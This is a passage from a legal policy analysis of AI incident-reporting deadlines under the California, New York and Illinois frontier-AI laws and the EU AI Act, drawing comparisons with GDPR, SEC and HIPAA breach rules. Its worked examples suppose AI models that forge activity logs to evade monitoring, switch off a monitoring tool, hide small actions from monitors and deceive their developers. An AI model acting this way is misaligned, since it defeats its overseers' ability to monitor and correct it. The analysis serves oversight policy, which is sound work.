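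California and Illinois let officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but officials must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include other states. It may consider the same risks but doesn't have to.

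None of the three laws requires officials to share a report with the federal government or sets a deadline for doing so. California officials could receive a warning within 15 days and never pass it on. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. The wording of New York's law seems to permit this, and the state's regulator is a financial one. New York exempts shared reports from its own public records law, but it can't exempt them from another state's, so it would need to know how the receiving state would protect them.

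### The annual reports

The public will learn about incidents mainly from annual reports containing anonymized and aggregated information. California must produce these reports from 1 January 2027 and New York from 1 January 2028, while Illinois must finish its first by 1 January 2029. Each state's report goes to its governor and legislature. New York and Illinois must also recommend any needed changes to the law, which could include changes to the deadlines for reporting incidents.

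These reports will come too late to serve as warnings. If a developer reports an incident in Illinois in the first week of January 2027, the state could wait almost two years before mentioning it. With so few developers, it will also be hard to keep them anonymous. Readers may guess the company if a report says that one incident occurred and involved a cyberattack, but they would learn almost nothing if the agency removed that detail. Even a count of incidents would help, though. California's first report should show whether developers reported any critical safety incidents in 2026, which outsiders currently have no reliable way of knowing.

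### How New York narrowed its trigger

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline stayed the same from the first version of the law to the last, but the events that trigger it changed almost completely. The Senate sponsors produced the final text of the original bill on 9 June 2025. The bill passed three days later and reached Governor Hochul on 9 December, according to the bill tracker Open States.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required reports of "safety incidents", which included actual catastrophes. An event that injured no one could also qualify if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" and involved a model acting on its own initiative, theft or accidental release of the model's weights, a critical failure of the company's controls, or unauthorized use of the model.

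When Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, she announced an agreement to amend it. Her memo, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a deadline of 72 hours from a determination that an incident had occurred, and didn't mention reasonable belief. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, restored the reference to reasonable belief, which closed what could have been a large loophole for companies that were slow to determine whether an incident had occurred.

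| | Bill of June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | All frontier developers |
| Distilled models | Covered if their own computing cost exceeded $5 million | No separate rule |
| Trigger | Catastrophe, or a listed event showing increased risk | California's four kinds of incident |
| Scale of catastrophe | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
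| 72 hours run from | Learning of the incident, or facts supporting reasonable belief | Determination, or facts supporting reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| 24-hour disclosure | None | Required for imminent danger |
| Public records exemption for incident reports | None in the bill | Yes |

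Suppose a filter that blocks help with biological weapons fails for a week. Staff find that several users received dangerous instructions, but nobody has acted on them. Under the June 2025 bill, this would have been a critical failure of a technical control that showed increased risk, and the company would have had 72 hours to report it. Under the amended law, the company does not have to report it because nobody has been harmed and the model didn't deceive its developer.

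The amendment made New York's law less useful overall to a regulator that wants early warning of dangers, even though it extended the law to smaller companies and added the emergency rule. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), aligning the law with California's was meant to address the governor's concern that the original lacked specificity. California's definition is more specific, and companies benefit from having one definition in every state.

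Section 1422 omits one of the governor's promised clarifications. The memo would have let a developer describe the limits of what it knew when an outside company had modified the model involved. The omission matters most to companies that publish their models' weights, because they can't see what others do with the weights. They can probably still explain those limits in the "short and plain statement", but the law doesn't expressly permit it.

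### New York's preparations

The new office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

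DIGIT opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law a week after the portal opened, with hiring still under way. It is unclear whether DIGIT has opened the separate channel for incident reports that section 1422 requires. A developer with an incident on 1 January would need that channel by 4 January.

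Registration gives DIGIT three contacts at each large developer, so officials will know whom to call when a report lacks detail. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they don't have to register. DIGIT may first learn that such a company exists when it files an incident report, and has no list of these companies to check for missing reports.

### Why 15 days, and why 72 hours

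None of the three states has given a clear public reason for the length of its deadline. California's findings describe timely reporting as "essential" for keeping authorities informed of risks, but that would justify a two-day deadline as well as a 15-day one. New York's findings repeat much of that passage but mention only monitoring, whereas California's refer to helping the government "monitor, assess, and respond". The omission is odd because New York has the shorter deadline. The Illinois act has no findings.

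Illinois seems to have wanted to be consistent with New York. Its list of report contents closely follows the June 2025 New York bill, which suggests that the drafters worked from that text. In WAND's *AI regulation*, the House sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, said that the provisions "closely mirror what is already law in New York and California". That is true of the definition and the 24-hour rule, but California's ordinary deadline is five times as long.

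The legislature had little time to debate the point. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the sponsor filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026. The Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. When the governor signed it, Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer through regulation (Daily Herald). This comparison supports having safeguards but doesn't justify a specific number of hours.

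The strongest argument for allowing 15 days is that deception can be hard to assess. Staff may need to reproduce the model's behavior, check whether it was a mistake and judge what it implies about catastrophic risk. A hurried report could be wrong, and after several wrong reports officials might start ignoring them. But depending on what "discovered" means, the developer can do much of this work before it has "discovered" an incident. California would then give it 15 more days to write a report that need only be a few sentences long.

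The case for 72 hours is stronger because the report is short and the developer can amend it. Speed also matters most for deception, because the authorities may still be able to prevent harm. It matters less for a theft of model weights that became reportable only when someone died. The 12 days between California's deadline and New York's may matter little if the weights were stolen months earlier.

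## Deciding when the clock starts

The due date of a report depends on the moment from which the law counts, and a single incident can offer several. The four possible starting points usually come in this order:

- occurrence, when the event happens
- awareness, when someone in the company learns of the event
- reasonable belief, when the company has facts that would lead a sensible person to think the event is reportable
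- determination, when the company formally decides that it is

A developer is aware of an event once it knows what happened, but reasonable belief and determination also involve judging the event's legal status. Staff may know for weeks that a model switched off a monitoring tool before anyone asks whether the law requires a report.

Incident deadlines in the EU's Code run from awareness of the incident, and those in Illinois run from reasonable belief. New York's law refers to both reasonable belief and determination. California's uses "discovering", which could mean awareness or something later. No incident deadline in the Code or the four laws runs from when the incident occurs.

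### The parts of the reporting lag

The delay before the clock starts has two parts, which gives a fuller formula for a developer that uses all the time it has:

reporting lag = detection time + recognition time + statutory period

Detection time runs from the event until the first sign of it appears in the company's records or reaches its staff. Recognition time runs from that sign until the legal clock starts. The statutory period, which is the number of hours or days the law then allows, is the only one of the three that legislators have fixed.

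Suppose a model in internal use forges entries in its activity log on day 0 to get around its developer's monitoring, and the forgery qualifies as a critical safety incident. An automated monitor logs a mismatch on day 10, but nobody reads the alert. On day 20 an engineer reads it and works out what the model did. On day 40 the company's lawyers determine that the incident is reportable.

| Starting point | Clock starts | Due with a 3-day period | Due with a 15-day period |
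|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 15 |
| Awareness, if an unread alert counts | Day 10 | Day 13 | Day 25 |
| Reasonable belief | Day 20 | Day 23 | Day 35 |
| Determination | Day 40 | Day 43 | Day 55 |

(If an unread alert doesn't count, awareness also begins on day 20.)

If the deadline is three days after determination, the lag is 10 + 30 + 3 = 43 days, and the legal period accounts for three of them. Cutting that period from 15 days to three always shortens the lag by 12 days, but starting the clock at reasonable belief instead of determination shortens it by 20 days here. A 15-day deadline from reasonable belief therefore falls eight days before a three-day deadline from determination.

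Starting the clock when the incident occurs gives the earliest deadlines, but this company couldn't meet them because both pass before the engineer reads the alert. Such a rule would give companies a strong reason to monitor their models closely. But a company that found an old incident would already be late, so reporting it would mean admitting a violation, and some companies would be tempted to keep quiet.

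### Open questions in California and New York

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection misstated California's starting point in the synopsis of its September 2025 analysis, writing that developers must report "within 15 days of the incident". Five pages later, the committee correctly gives the deadline as 15 days from discovering the incident. The statute overrides the synopsis, so the report in the example is due on day 35 rather than day 15.

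The date is uncertain because the statute's reporting section doesn't define "discovering the critical safety incident". A company could argue that it discovers a critical safety incident only when it knows that the event is one, which would be day 40. The state could answer that a company can discover an incident before it knows that the incident meets the legal definition.

The wording favors the state. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the emergency rule applies when a developer "discovers that" an incident poses an imminent risk, which means the developer has reached a conclusion about it. The 15-day rule refers only to discovering the incident. Developers can also amend their reports when they discover more, so they aren't expected to finish their analysis before filing. Day 20 is the most natural starting point, with a report due on day 35.

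New York's law joins its two starting points with "or". The report is due on day 43 if the clock starts at the determination, and on day 23 if it starts at reasonable belief. The earlier date probably applies. If a company could choose the later one, a report that was overdue on day 24 would be on time again when the lawyers finished on day 40, which makes little sense. Legislators also restored the words about reasonable belief after the governor's memo had left them out, so they presumably wanted those words to have some effect.

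The better reading is that the clock starts at whichever moment comes earlier. Determination still matters under this reading, because a cautious company may declare an incident before the facts fully support one. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* likewise describes New York's deadline as based on reasonable belief.

### How older disclosure rules define the start

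Regulators of personal data, securities and health records have dealt with the same problem for years. Their rules don't govern reports under the AI laws, but a court interpreting "aware" or "discovering" may well look at them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to notify the regulator of a personal data breach without undue delay and, if feasible, within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that a company is aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. If an employee loses a USB stick of unencrypted customer data, the company is aware when it realizes the stick is gone, even if it can't tell whether anyone has read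 it. If the company detects a possible intruder in its network, it becomes aware once it has confirmed that the intruder reached personal data.

A company listed in the US must disclose a cyberattack to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, starts the clock at that decision rather than when the company discovers the attack. The SEC says that deciding what is material takes "an informed and deliberative process", but to keep companies from putting off the decision, it requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay". The SEC had proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" but changed the wording in response to concerns about timing, according to Gerding (2023), an SEC official.

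The US health-data rule starts the clock earliest. Under eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, a breach counts as discovered on the first day the company knows of it, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". Lawyers call the second case constructive knowledge. The company must then notify the people affected without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more people, it must notify the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at the same time.

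Applied to the dates in the example, as if the incident were a data breach or cyberattack, the rules would work as follows.

| Rule | Clock starts | Latest due date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Day 20, when the engineer is reasonably certain | Day 23 |
| US securities | Day 40, if 20 days of legal review was reasonable | Day 44 to 46, ignoring holidays |
| US health data | Day 10, if diligent staff would have read the alert that day | Day 70, or sooner if waiting would be unreasonable |

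The health rule has the strictest starting point and the latest outer limit, so a strict starting point doesn't guarantee a quick report. The GDPR starts the clock fairly early and sets a short deadline, so the regulator is told soonest.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Under the health rule, a company is deemed to know about a breach if any member of its workforce or any of its agents knows about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The 60 days therefore start when a nurse notices a breach, even if she tells nobody. The knowledge of the person who committed the breach, such as an employee who stole records, doesn't count.

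EU data law is less definite. In *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, Rasle (2022) complained that the draft guidelines didn't say whether "aware" referred to top management or to any employee. He wrote that staff in some companies deliberately put off telling senior managers about a breach because they mistakenly believe this delays the start of the 72-hour deadline. The final guidelines tell companies to report breaches to the right level of management, but still don't say whose awareness starts the clock.

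Ireland's privacy regulator had to deal with a delay of this kind at Twitter. A bug had made some users' protected accounts public when they changed their email addresses. Twitter's Irish company was legally responsible for the data, and the US company, Twitter Inc., processed it. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
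|---|---|
| 4 November 2014 | The bug enters the software |
| 26 December 2018 | An outside contractor receives a report of the bug |
| 29 December | The contractor passes its assessment to Twitter Inc. |
| 2 January 2019 | Twitter Inc. starts its security review |
| 3 January | Twitter Inc. identifies a potential personal data breach |
| 4 January | Staff open an incident ticket but fail to add the data protection officer |
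| 7 January | The Irish company learns of the breach |
| 8 January | The Irish company notifies the regulator |

The Irish company argued that it had reported within a day of learning about the breach. The regulator held that it should have known by 3 January at the latest, so the 72 hours ran out on 6 January. The regulator also rejected the winter holidays as an excuse for the gap before the security review, since Twitter's services kept running. It fined the company $500,000 for reporting late and keeping poor records of the breach.

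This was stricter than the EDPB's guidelines, under which a company is "in principle" aware only once its processor tells it. The regulator reasoned that a company could otherwise escape its deadline whenever its processor was slow to report. A research lab owned by a larger technology company would probably face a similar argument if the parent's security team discovered an AI incident and forgot to tell the lab.

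The dispute with Twitter concerned the four days from 3 to 7 January. The bug was more than four years old by then, so nearly all of the reporting lag was the time it took to detect the bug, which the 72-hour deadline did not limit.

Under the health rule, an agent's discovery of a breach counts as the company's, but if an independent contractor discovers it, the company's clock starts only when the contractor tells the company. HHS's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009) suggests that companies settle the timing of such notices in their contracts. AI developers could do the same with outside evaluators. If an evaluator sees a model deceive its developer on 1 March but reports it only on 20 March, a contract requiring a phone call within a day would prevent the delay and the argument over which date counts.

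The reporting sections in California and New York refer only to what the "frontier developer" discovers or learns. Under ordinary US agency principles, employers are generally taken to know what employees learn about matters within their jobs. The safety engineer's understanding on day 20 would therefore count as the developer's knowledge, but a rumor heard by someone in payroll probably wouldn't.

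The state laws don't say whether a company has learned a set of facts when different employees each know only some of them. For example, one engineer may know that a model edited a log, and another that it copied files to an outside server, without either suspecting an incident. Applying a reasonable-diligence test would at least involve considering whether a careful company would have connected the two facts.

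### Whether an unread alert is discovery

On day 10 of the example, the company's records contain evidence of the incident, but no one has seen it. Under the EDPB's approach, an alert doesn't by itself make a company aware of a breach, but the company must act on the alert and establish whether a breach has happened.

Under the health rule, the clock instead starts when a diligent company would have discovered the breach. HHS defines reasonable diligence as the "business care and prudence" expected of someone trying to meet a legal requirement in similar circumstances. A company can be liable for missing a breach it should have found, so HHS advises companies to have reasonable systems for discovering breaches and to train staff to report them quickly.

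Treating every alert as discovery would be unworkable. A company whose monitor raises 2,000 alerts a day would start about 60,000 clocks a month, even if only one of those alerts proved serious. A diligence test is more practical because it can account for how urgent an alert looked. Diligent staff would read a warning of possible weight theft within hours, but might reasonably leave an alert about a minor formatting error unread for weeks.

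The monitor may be an AI model, and it may send a plain-English alert that another model has forged its log. The health rule refers to what a person knows, so it wouldn't attribute the monitor's "knowledge" to the company. But the company would struggle to argue that diligent staff could have left such an alert unread for ten days.

The reporting sections in California and New York have no diligence test. "Discovering" and "learning facts" both suggest actual knowledge, and legislators who wanted constructive knowledge could have copied the health rule. An unread alert therefore probably doesn't start the clock in either state.

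In California, a large developer that ignores alerts can still break the law by violating its own safety framework. It must publish a framework describing how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it must follow that framework. If it commits there to reviewing serious alerts within 24 hours, leaving one unread for ten days is a violation, even if it later files the incident report on time. But the developer writes the framework and can avoid specific commitments, and smaller frontier developers don't need one.

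### Delaying by not investigating

Starting points that depend on knowledge give companies a reason to learn slowly. The older rules all try to remove it.

The EDPB allows a company a "short period of investigation" after a first warning, during which the company may not yet count as aware of a breach. It must start investigating as soon as possible and should normally finish soon after the warning. If it fails to act in time and a breach did occur, regulators could treat this as a failure to notify.

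In the power-grid example given earlier, an AI company found on 6 May that attackers had probably used its model, and confirmed it on 20 May. If "aware" means the same in the Code as in the GDPR, the suspicion wouldn't start the two-day deadline immediately, but the company would have to investigate it quickly. If a proper check should have taken a day, the AI Office could argue that the company should have been aware on 7 May and reported by 9 May.

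HHS was stricter. In 2009 it rejected requests from commenters to treat a suspected breach as discovered only after the company had confirmed all the facts. The time runs from when the incident is first known, "even if it is initially unclear whether the incident constitutes a breach". Letting an investigation lag for 30 days would be an unreasonable delay, and so would waiting until day 60 to send a notice that was ready on day 10. If an employee reports a laptop stolen and it turns up in another secure office the next day, the company doesn't have to notify anyone. HHS rejected similar requests again in the 2013 commentary, which is reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*.

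The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy, reports that despite clear guidance, a growing number of companies treat a breach as discovered only once they finish investigating it, or even once they finish reviewing the affected documents. If health companies interpret an explicit rule this loosely, AI developers may well do the same with "discovering", which California leaves undefined.

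The SEC gives companies time to decide whether an incident is material, but they can't delay the decision unreasonably. One of the SEC's examples of unreasonable delay, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*, is putting off the responsible committee's meeting past the normal time. A company also can't wait just because an investigation is still going on. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* notes that when attackers reach a company's "crown jewels", the company may be able to judge the attack material without complete information. An AI developer's crown jewels would surely include the weights of its best model.

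A case under another SEC rule shows how little time a company may have to decide that an event is minor. In April 2021 an outsider warned Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, of a possible intrusion through the virtual private network used for remote access. According to the SEC (2024), ICE could tell immediately that an attacker had planted malicious code. Insurance Journal's *SEC Fines NYSE Parent Intercontinental Exchange $10M Over Cyber Incident* (2024) reports that ICE investigated for four days before classifying the intrusion as minor, and didn't tell its subsidiaries during that time.

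The subsidiaries were subject to Regulation SCI, which covers the technology of securities markets. As the law firm O'Melveny explains, they had to notify the SEC immediately, and in writing within 24 hours, once there was "a reasonable basis to conclude" that an intrusion had happened. The rule has an exception for minor events, but the SEC's enforcement director, quoted in Global Trading's *ICE accepts SEC penalty for regulatory reporting failure*, said it applies only if a company can reasonably judge the event minor "right away". He added that in this case, SEC staff had contacted the companies first.

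ICE agreed to pay $10 million. It told The Record that the failed attack had "zero impact on market operations". That may be true, but the charge was about how long the company took to tell the regulator.

The state AI laws contain much less about stalling. In New York and Illinois, a company that avoids gathering the facts may never reach a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so its clock may never start. US courts often treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it. That approach might apply to a manager who tells staff not to open an alert, but it wouldn't apply to a company that is merely careless or has too few people reading alerts.

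### Incidents made up of many small events

Some incidents have no clear start date. For example, a model might hide a dozen small actions from its monitors over three months, each too minor to show materially increased catastrophic risk on its own, even though together they clearly do.

The SEC faced the same problem with cyberattacks. It proposed that companies disclose individually minor attacks once they became material in total, but dropped the idea after commenters objected that it was vague and that tracking every attack would cost too much. It relied instead on its definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". If one attacker breaks in many times in similar ways, a company can't avoid disclosure by judging each break-in separately.

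The definition of a critical safety incident has no such wording. A state could still argue that a dozen related deceptions by one model are a single incident, and that the 72-hour reporting period in New York and Illinois starts when someone has seen enough of them to recognize the pattern. A developer that reviews and closes each alert separately might never see the pattern, so the 72 hours might never start.

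### Proving when the clock started

Because the state report forms needn't include the date of discovery, the best evidence of it will usually be the developer's own records. Twitter's records didn't mention the problems that had kept the Irish company from hearing about the breach sooner, and the regulator had to ask repeatedly before the sequence of events was clear. The GDPR requires companies to document breaches well enough for a regulator to check whether they notified on time, and the regulator found that Twitter had broken this rule too.

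An AI developer would be wise to record when each alert appeared, who read it, what they concluded and when they told someone else. In the example, these records would show that the engineer understood the incident on day 20. That evidence would help the company if it filed on day 22 but hurt it if it filed on day 43.

The health rule also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that it made every required notification or that there was no breach. The reporting sections in California and New York contain nothing similar. A state that suspected a late report would presumably have to prove the date of discovery, mostly from documents that the developer wrote and holds.

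## What must be reported during months of internal use

A company can use a dangerous model for months without a reportable incident, so the incident deadlines may never start. State authorities then depend on periodic summaries of the risks from internal use. The information the EU's AI Office receives depends on whether a model available only to the company's staff already counts as being on the market.

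### How long companies use models before release

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, collects this case and several newer ones from the companies' own documents. (The current version of this legal commentary dates from May 2026.)

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models. By then it had made Google's data centers, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it was built on. Anthropic's staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of its training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". They also used Claude Opus 4.7 substantially before its release. OpenAI's staff used an unfinished version of GPT-5.5.

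The 2026 passages that Pistillo quotes don't say when internal use began, so we can't tell from them whether six months is still typical. OpenAI was testing Astra by 6 August 2026 and released it 28 days later, so its internal use lasted at least 28 days. The best average comes from METR's risk report for February and March 2026, which found the leading internal models about two months ahead of the leading public ones. That figure measures a lead in ability rather than the length of internal use, but it suggests that several weeks or months of internal use are normal.

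### Why internal models can be more dangerous

A company's best internal model is usually newer than the best one it sells, because staff can use a model as soon as it works, without waiting for the safety tests and launch preparations that come before a release to customers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) predicts that this gap will grow as models gain abilities useful for both attack and defense, and as companies use AI to speed up their own research.

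Internal models may also have fewer restrictions. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 test that led to the Hugging Face breach. A model that helps with AI research may need large amounts of computing power and access to the company's code, possibly including its security and oversight systems. A customer's copy of the same model would not have this access.

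Internal use greatly reduces the number of people who can misuse a model. A criminal can't ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon without first stealing it or getting inside the company. The main dangers are theft, misuse by staff, and the model acting against the company's wishes.

### California's quarterly summaries

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing.

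The developer has a lot of control over the timing. It doesn't need the office's approval for a different schedule, and "reasonable" has no definition. A developer could choose six months and leave the state to argue that this was too long. The section also sets no cutoff date for what each summary must cover. If a developer finishes an assessment on 30 March and files on 1 April, it might claim that the assessment belongs in the July summary.

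The word "any" leaves a larger gap. The developer has to summarize the assessments it makes, but this duty doesn't require it to make them, so a company that made none during the quarter would apparently have nothing to send.

The developer's published safety framework partly fills this gap. It must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" internally. If the framework promises an assessment before extensive use, the company breaks the law by skipping it, but the company writes that promise and decides what counts as extensive.

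Some dangerous findings may fall outside the summaries. Suppose tests show that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. The company could reason that its staff do not want to make one, so the finding concerns customers and not internal use. The state would then not learn of it until the public report at release. A finding that a model can break into computer systems on its own is harder to leave out, because such a model might attack the company's systems or escape from a test.

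The same problem arises if a company finds that its model greatly speeds up the development of the next one. The company has to include this in the summary only if it connects the speedup to a catastrophic risk, such as a model evading control. The EU's Code is broader because it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

The section doesn't specify what a summary must contain, or even require it to name the model. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer couldn't summarize an alarming assessment as reassuring. But it could probably describe the assessment in a paragraph and leave out the test scores.

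### Who can read the summaries

California keeps the summaries out of public records, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their risk assessments for internally used models. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of that requirement among the changes that narrowed the bill.

Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also limits how a warning can be used. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the list of reports that California officials may pass to other authorities, which includes incident reports and whistleblower reports but not the summaries. An emergency agency could therefore learn from a summary that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at hacking and have no clear authority to tell federal cybersecurity officials.

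Arnold and Llerena call such restrictions confusing, because assessments of internal models are among the most likely sources of information about national security. States often lack the expertise to act on this information. The risk of a leak is a good reason to use secure channels and keep the list of recipients short, but a weak reason to leave out the federal government. A state might reply that each extra recipient adds to that risk, and that a description of how a model gets around its monitors could help an attacker.

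California's annual public report won't mention the summaries either, because the law limits that report to critical safety incidents. Outsiders can't tell how many companies have filed summaries, or which of them chose a schedule longer than three months.

### The New York and Illinois versions

New York and Illinois copied California's three-month rule with some changes. The table compares the official texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly with California's.

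| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| A schedule other than three months | The developer specifies it | The developer requests it and the office must agree | The developer specifies it and the agency must agree |
| Sharing summaries with other governments | Not on the list of reports officials may pass on | At the office's discretion | Not on the list of reports officials may pass on |
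| Mention in the annual public report | The report covers only incidents | Possible, if the office considers the information relevant to safety | Possible, if the agency considers the information relevant to safety |

New York's version is the most useful to a regulator because its office can refuse a slow schedule and warn other authorities about what it reads. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office may also consider additional reporting requirements to improve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to set minimum contents for the summaries, or to require a notice when a company starts using a new model internally.

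Illinois starts requiring the summaries a year before it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. During 2027, a company must summarize any assessment it makes, but Illinois law won't require it to explain how it assesses internal use. This makes little practical difference to companies that already publish a framework under California's law.

New York's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) and its Illinois counterpart can also require disclosure statements from large developers well before release, because the duty covers developing and operating a model as well as deploying it. The Illinois statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. Officials would have a contact for questions about an internal model, but they wouldn't learn from the listed items that the model exists.

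None of the three states requires a public report on a model until the developer deploys it. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* uses the same wording as California's law on this point. Illinois also excludes access mainly for research from its definition of deployment, so a company could let university researchers in Illinois study a model for months before its public report to that state was due.

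### Whether the EU Act covers an unreleased model

The European Commission expects companies to give notice before training a large model that they plan to put on the EU market. It is unclear whether the AI Act applies at all to a model used only inside the company.

If staff are testing a new version built on the same pre-training run as a model that EU customers already use, the Commission counts both as one model, so the provider's duties continue. The uncertainty mostly concerns models from a new pre-training run.

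**The narrow reading** starts with Article 2, which applies the Act to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and to providers who place general-purpose models on the market. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, but Article 2 uses that phrase only for systems. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". And in ordinary language, a company that uses a model only internally hasn't placed it on the market.

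**The broad reading** relies on recital 97, which helps interpret the Act. The argument has three steps:

1. A provider that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, counts as having placed the model on the market.
2. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union".
3. Companies almost always build a model into a system before staff use it, because the weights do little without an interface, tools and permissions.

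On this reading, the model is on the market from the day the company gives its EU staff a working tool. Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to cover internal use.

The European Union's recital exempts a provider that uses its own model only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore treats them as ineligible for the exemption.

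According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines also list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market, along with offering it through a cloud service. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes these internal processes as ones that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Using a model to write much of the code for a company's chatbot might well qualify.

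The narrow reading also has the odd consequence that the Act could cover a specialized internal system, such as one that predicts protein shapes, but not a much more capable general-purpose model used inside the same company.

### Research use and location

A company's best argument against coverage is that it uses the model only for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service.

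Pistillo argues that the first exemption is narrow and compares it with the EU's chemicals regulation. That regulation gives special treatment to scientific research done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It separately defines research aimed at developing products, which can take place in a pilot plant or in full production. By analogy, training a small model to behave deceptively to study deception would be scientific research, but using the company's best model to build its next product would not.

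This answers Article 2(6) well, but not fully the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. The definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" and doesn't require the research to be scientific. A company whose researchers use a new model only to build its successor could still rely on that wording. Its position would be much weaker if its legal or personnel department also used the model, because recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of these activities.

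The broad reading also depends on use in the EU, so a US company could stay outside it by blocking an internal model in its European offices. But the Act also reaches foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, so sending the model's research results to a Paris team might bring the system within the Act. It is less certain that this would also trigger the duties for the model.

The broad reading seems stronger when EU staff use a systemic-risk model for everyday work, since the Commission's documents support it. The narrow reading is more likely to hold when a US research team is the only user. If a signatory later sells the model in the EU, its model report must describe how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, so the AI Office would at least learn about the internal use afterwards. If the model never leaves the company, the choice of reading may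 determine whether the AI Office learns about the use at all.

### A capability that appears 180 days before release

Suppose a company's staff in the US and Europe start using a new model on day 0, when it can already carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Nobody tests for this until day 45. The company files its quarterly summaries on day 60 and finishes assessing the risk from internal use on day 61. It releases the model on day 180. No critical safety incident occurs, and the company tells officials nothing informally.

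The table assumes that all three state laws are in force, that the company files with each state on the same day, and that it has signed the EU's Code.

| Who learns of the capability | From what | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | The next quarterly summary | Day 151 |
| AI Office, if internal use doesn't count as placing on the market | Model report | Day 180, with full test results up to day 201 |
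| AI Office, if internal use counts | Updated model report | No fixed day; day 82 if the company approves the update on day 75 |
| US federal government | No general duty to report | No deadline |
| The public | Release report | Day 180 |

(The AI Office would probably know before day 0 that the company was training a large model, but the notice of its size wouldn't mention the capability. If internal use counts as placing on the market, the first model report would be due by day 0, 45 days before anyone had tested for the capability.)

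The states wait 151 days: 45 for the company to run the test, 16 for it to finish the assessment, and 90 until the next filing date. In the formula for the reporting lag, the 90-day wait replaces the statutory period that would follow an incident. Unlike an incident deadline, its length depends on when the company happens to finish the assessment. If the company had finished on day 59 instead of day 61, the states could have read about it on day 60, 91 days earlier.

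Other changes to the example would delay California's first notice further.

| Change | California first learns of the capability |
|---|---|
| The company chose a six-month schedule | Day 180, from the release report; the next summary isn't due until about day 242 |
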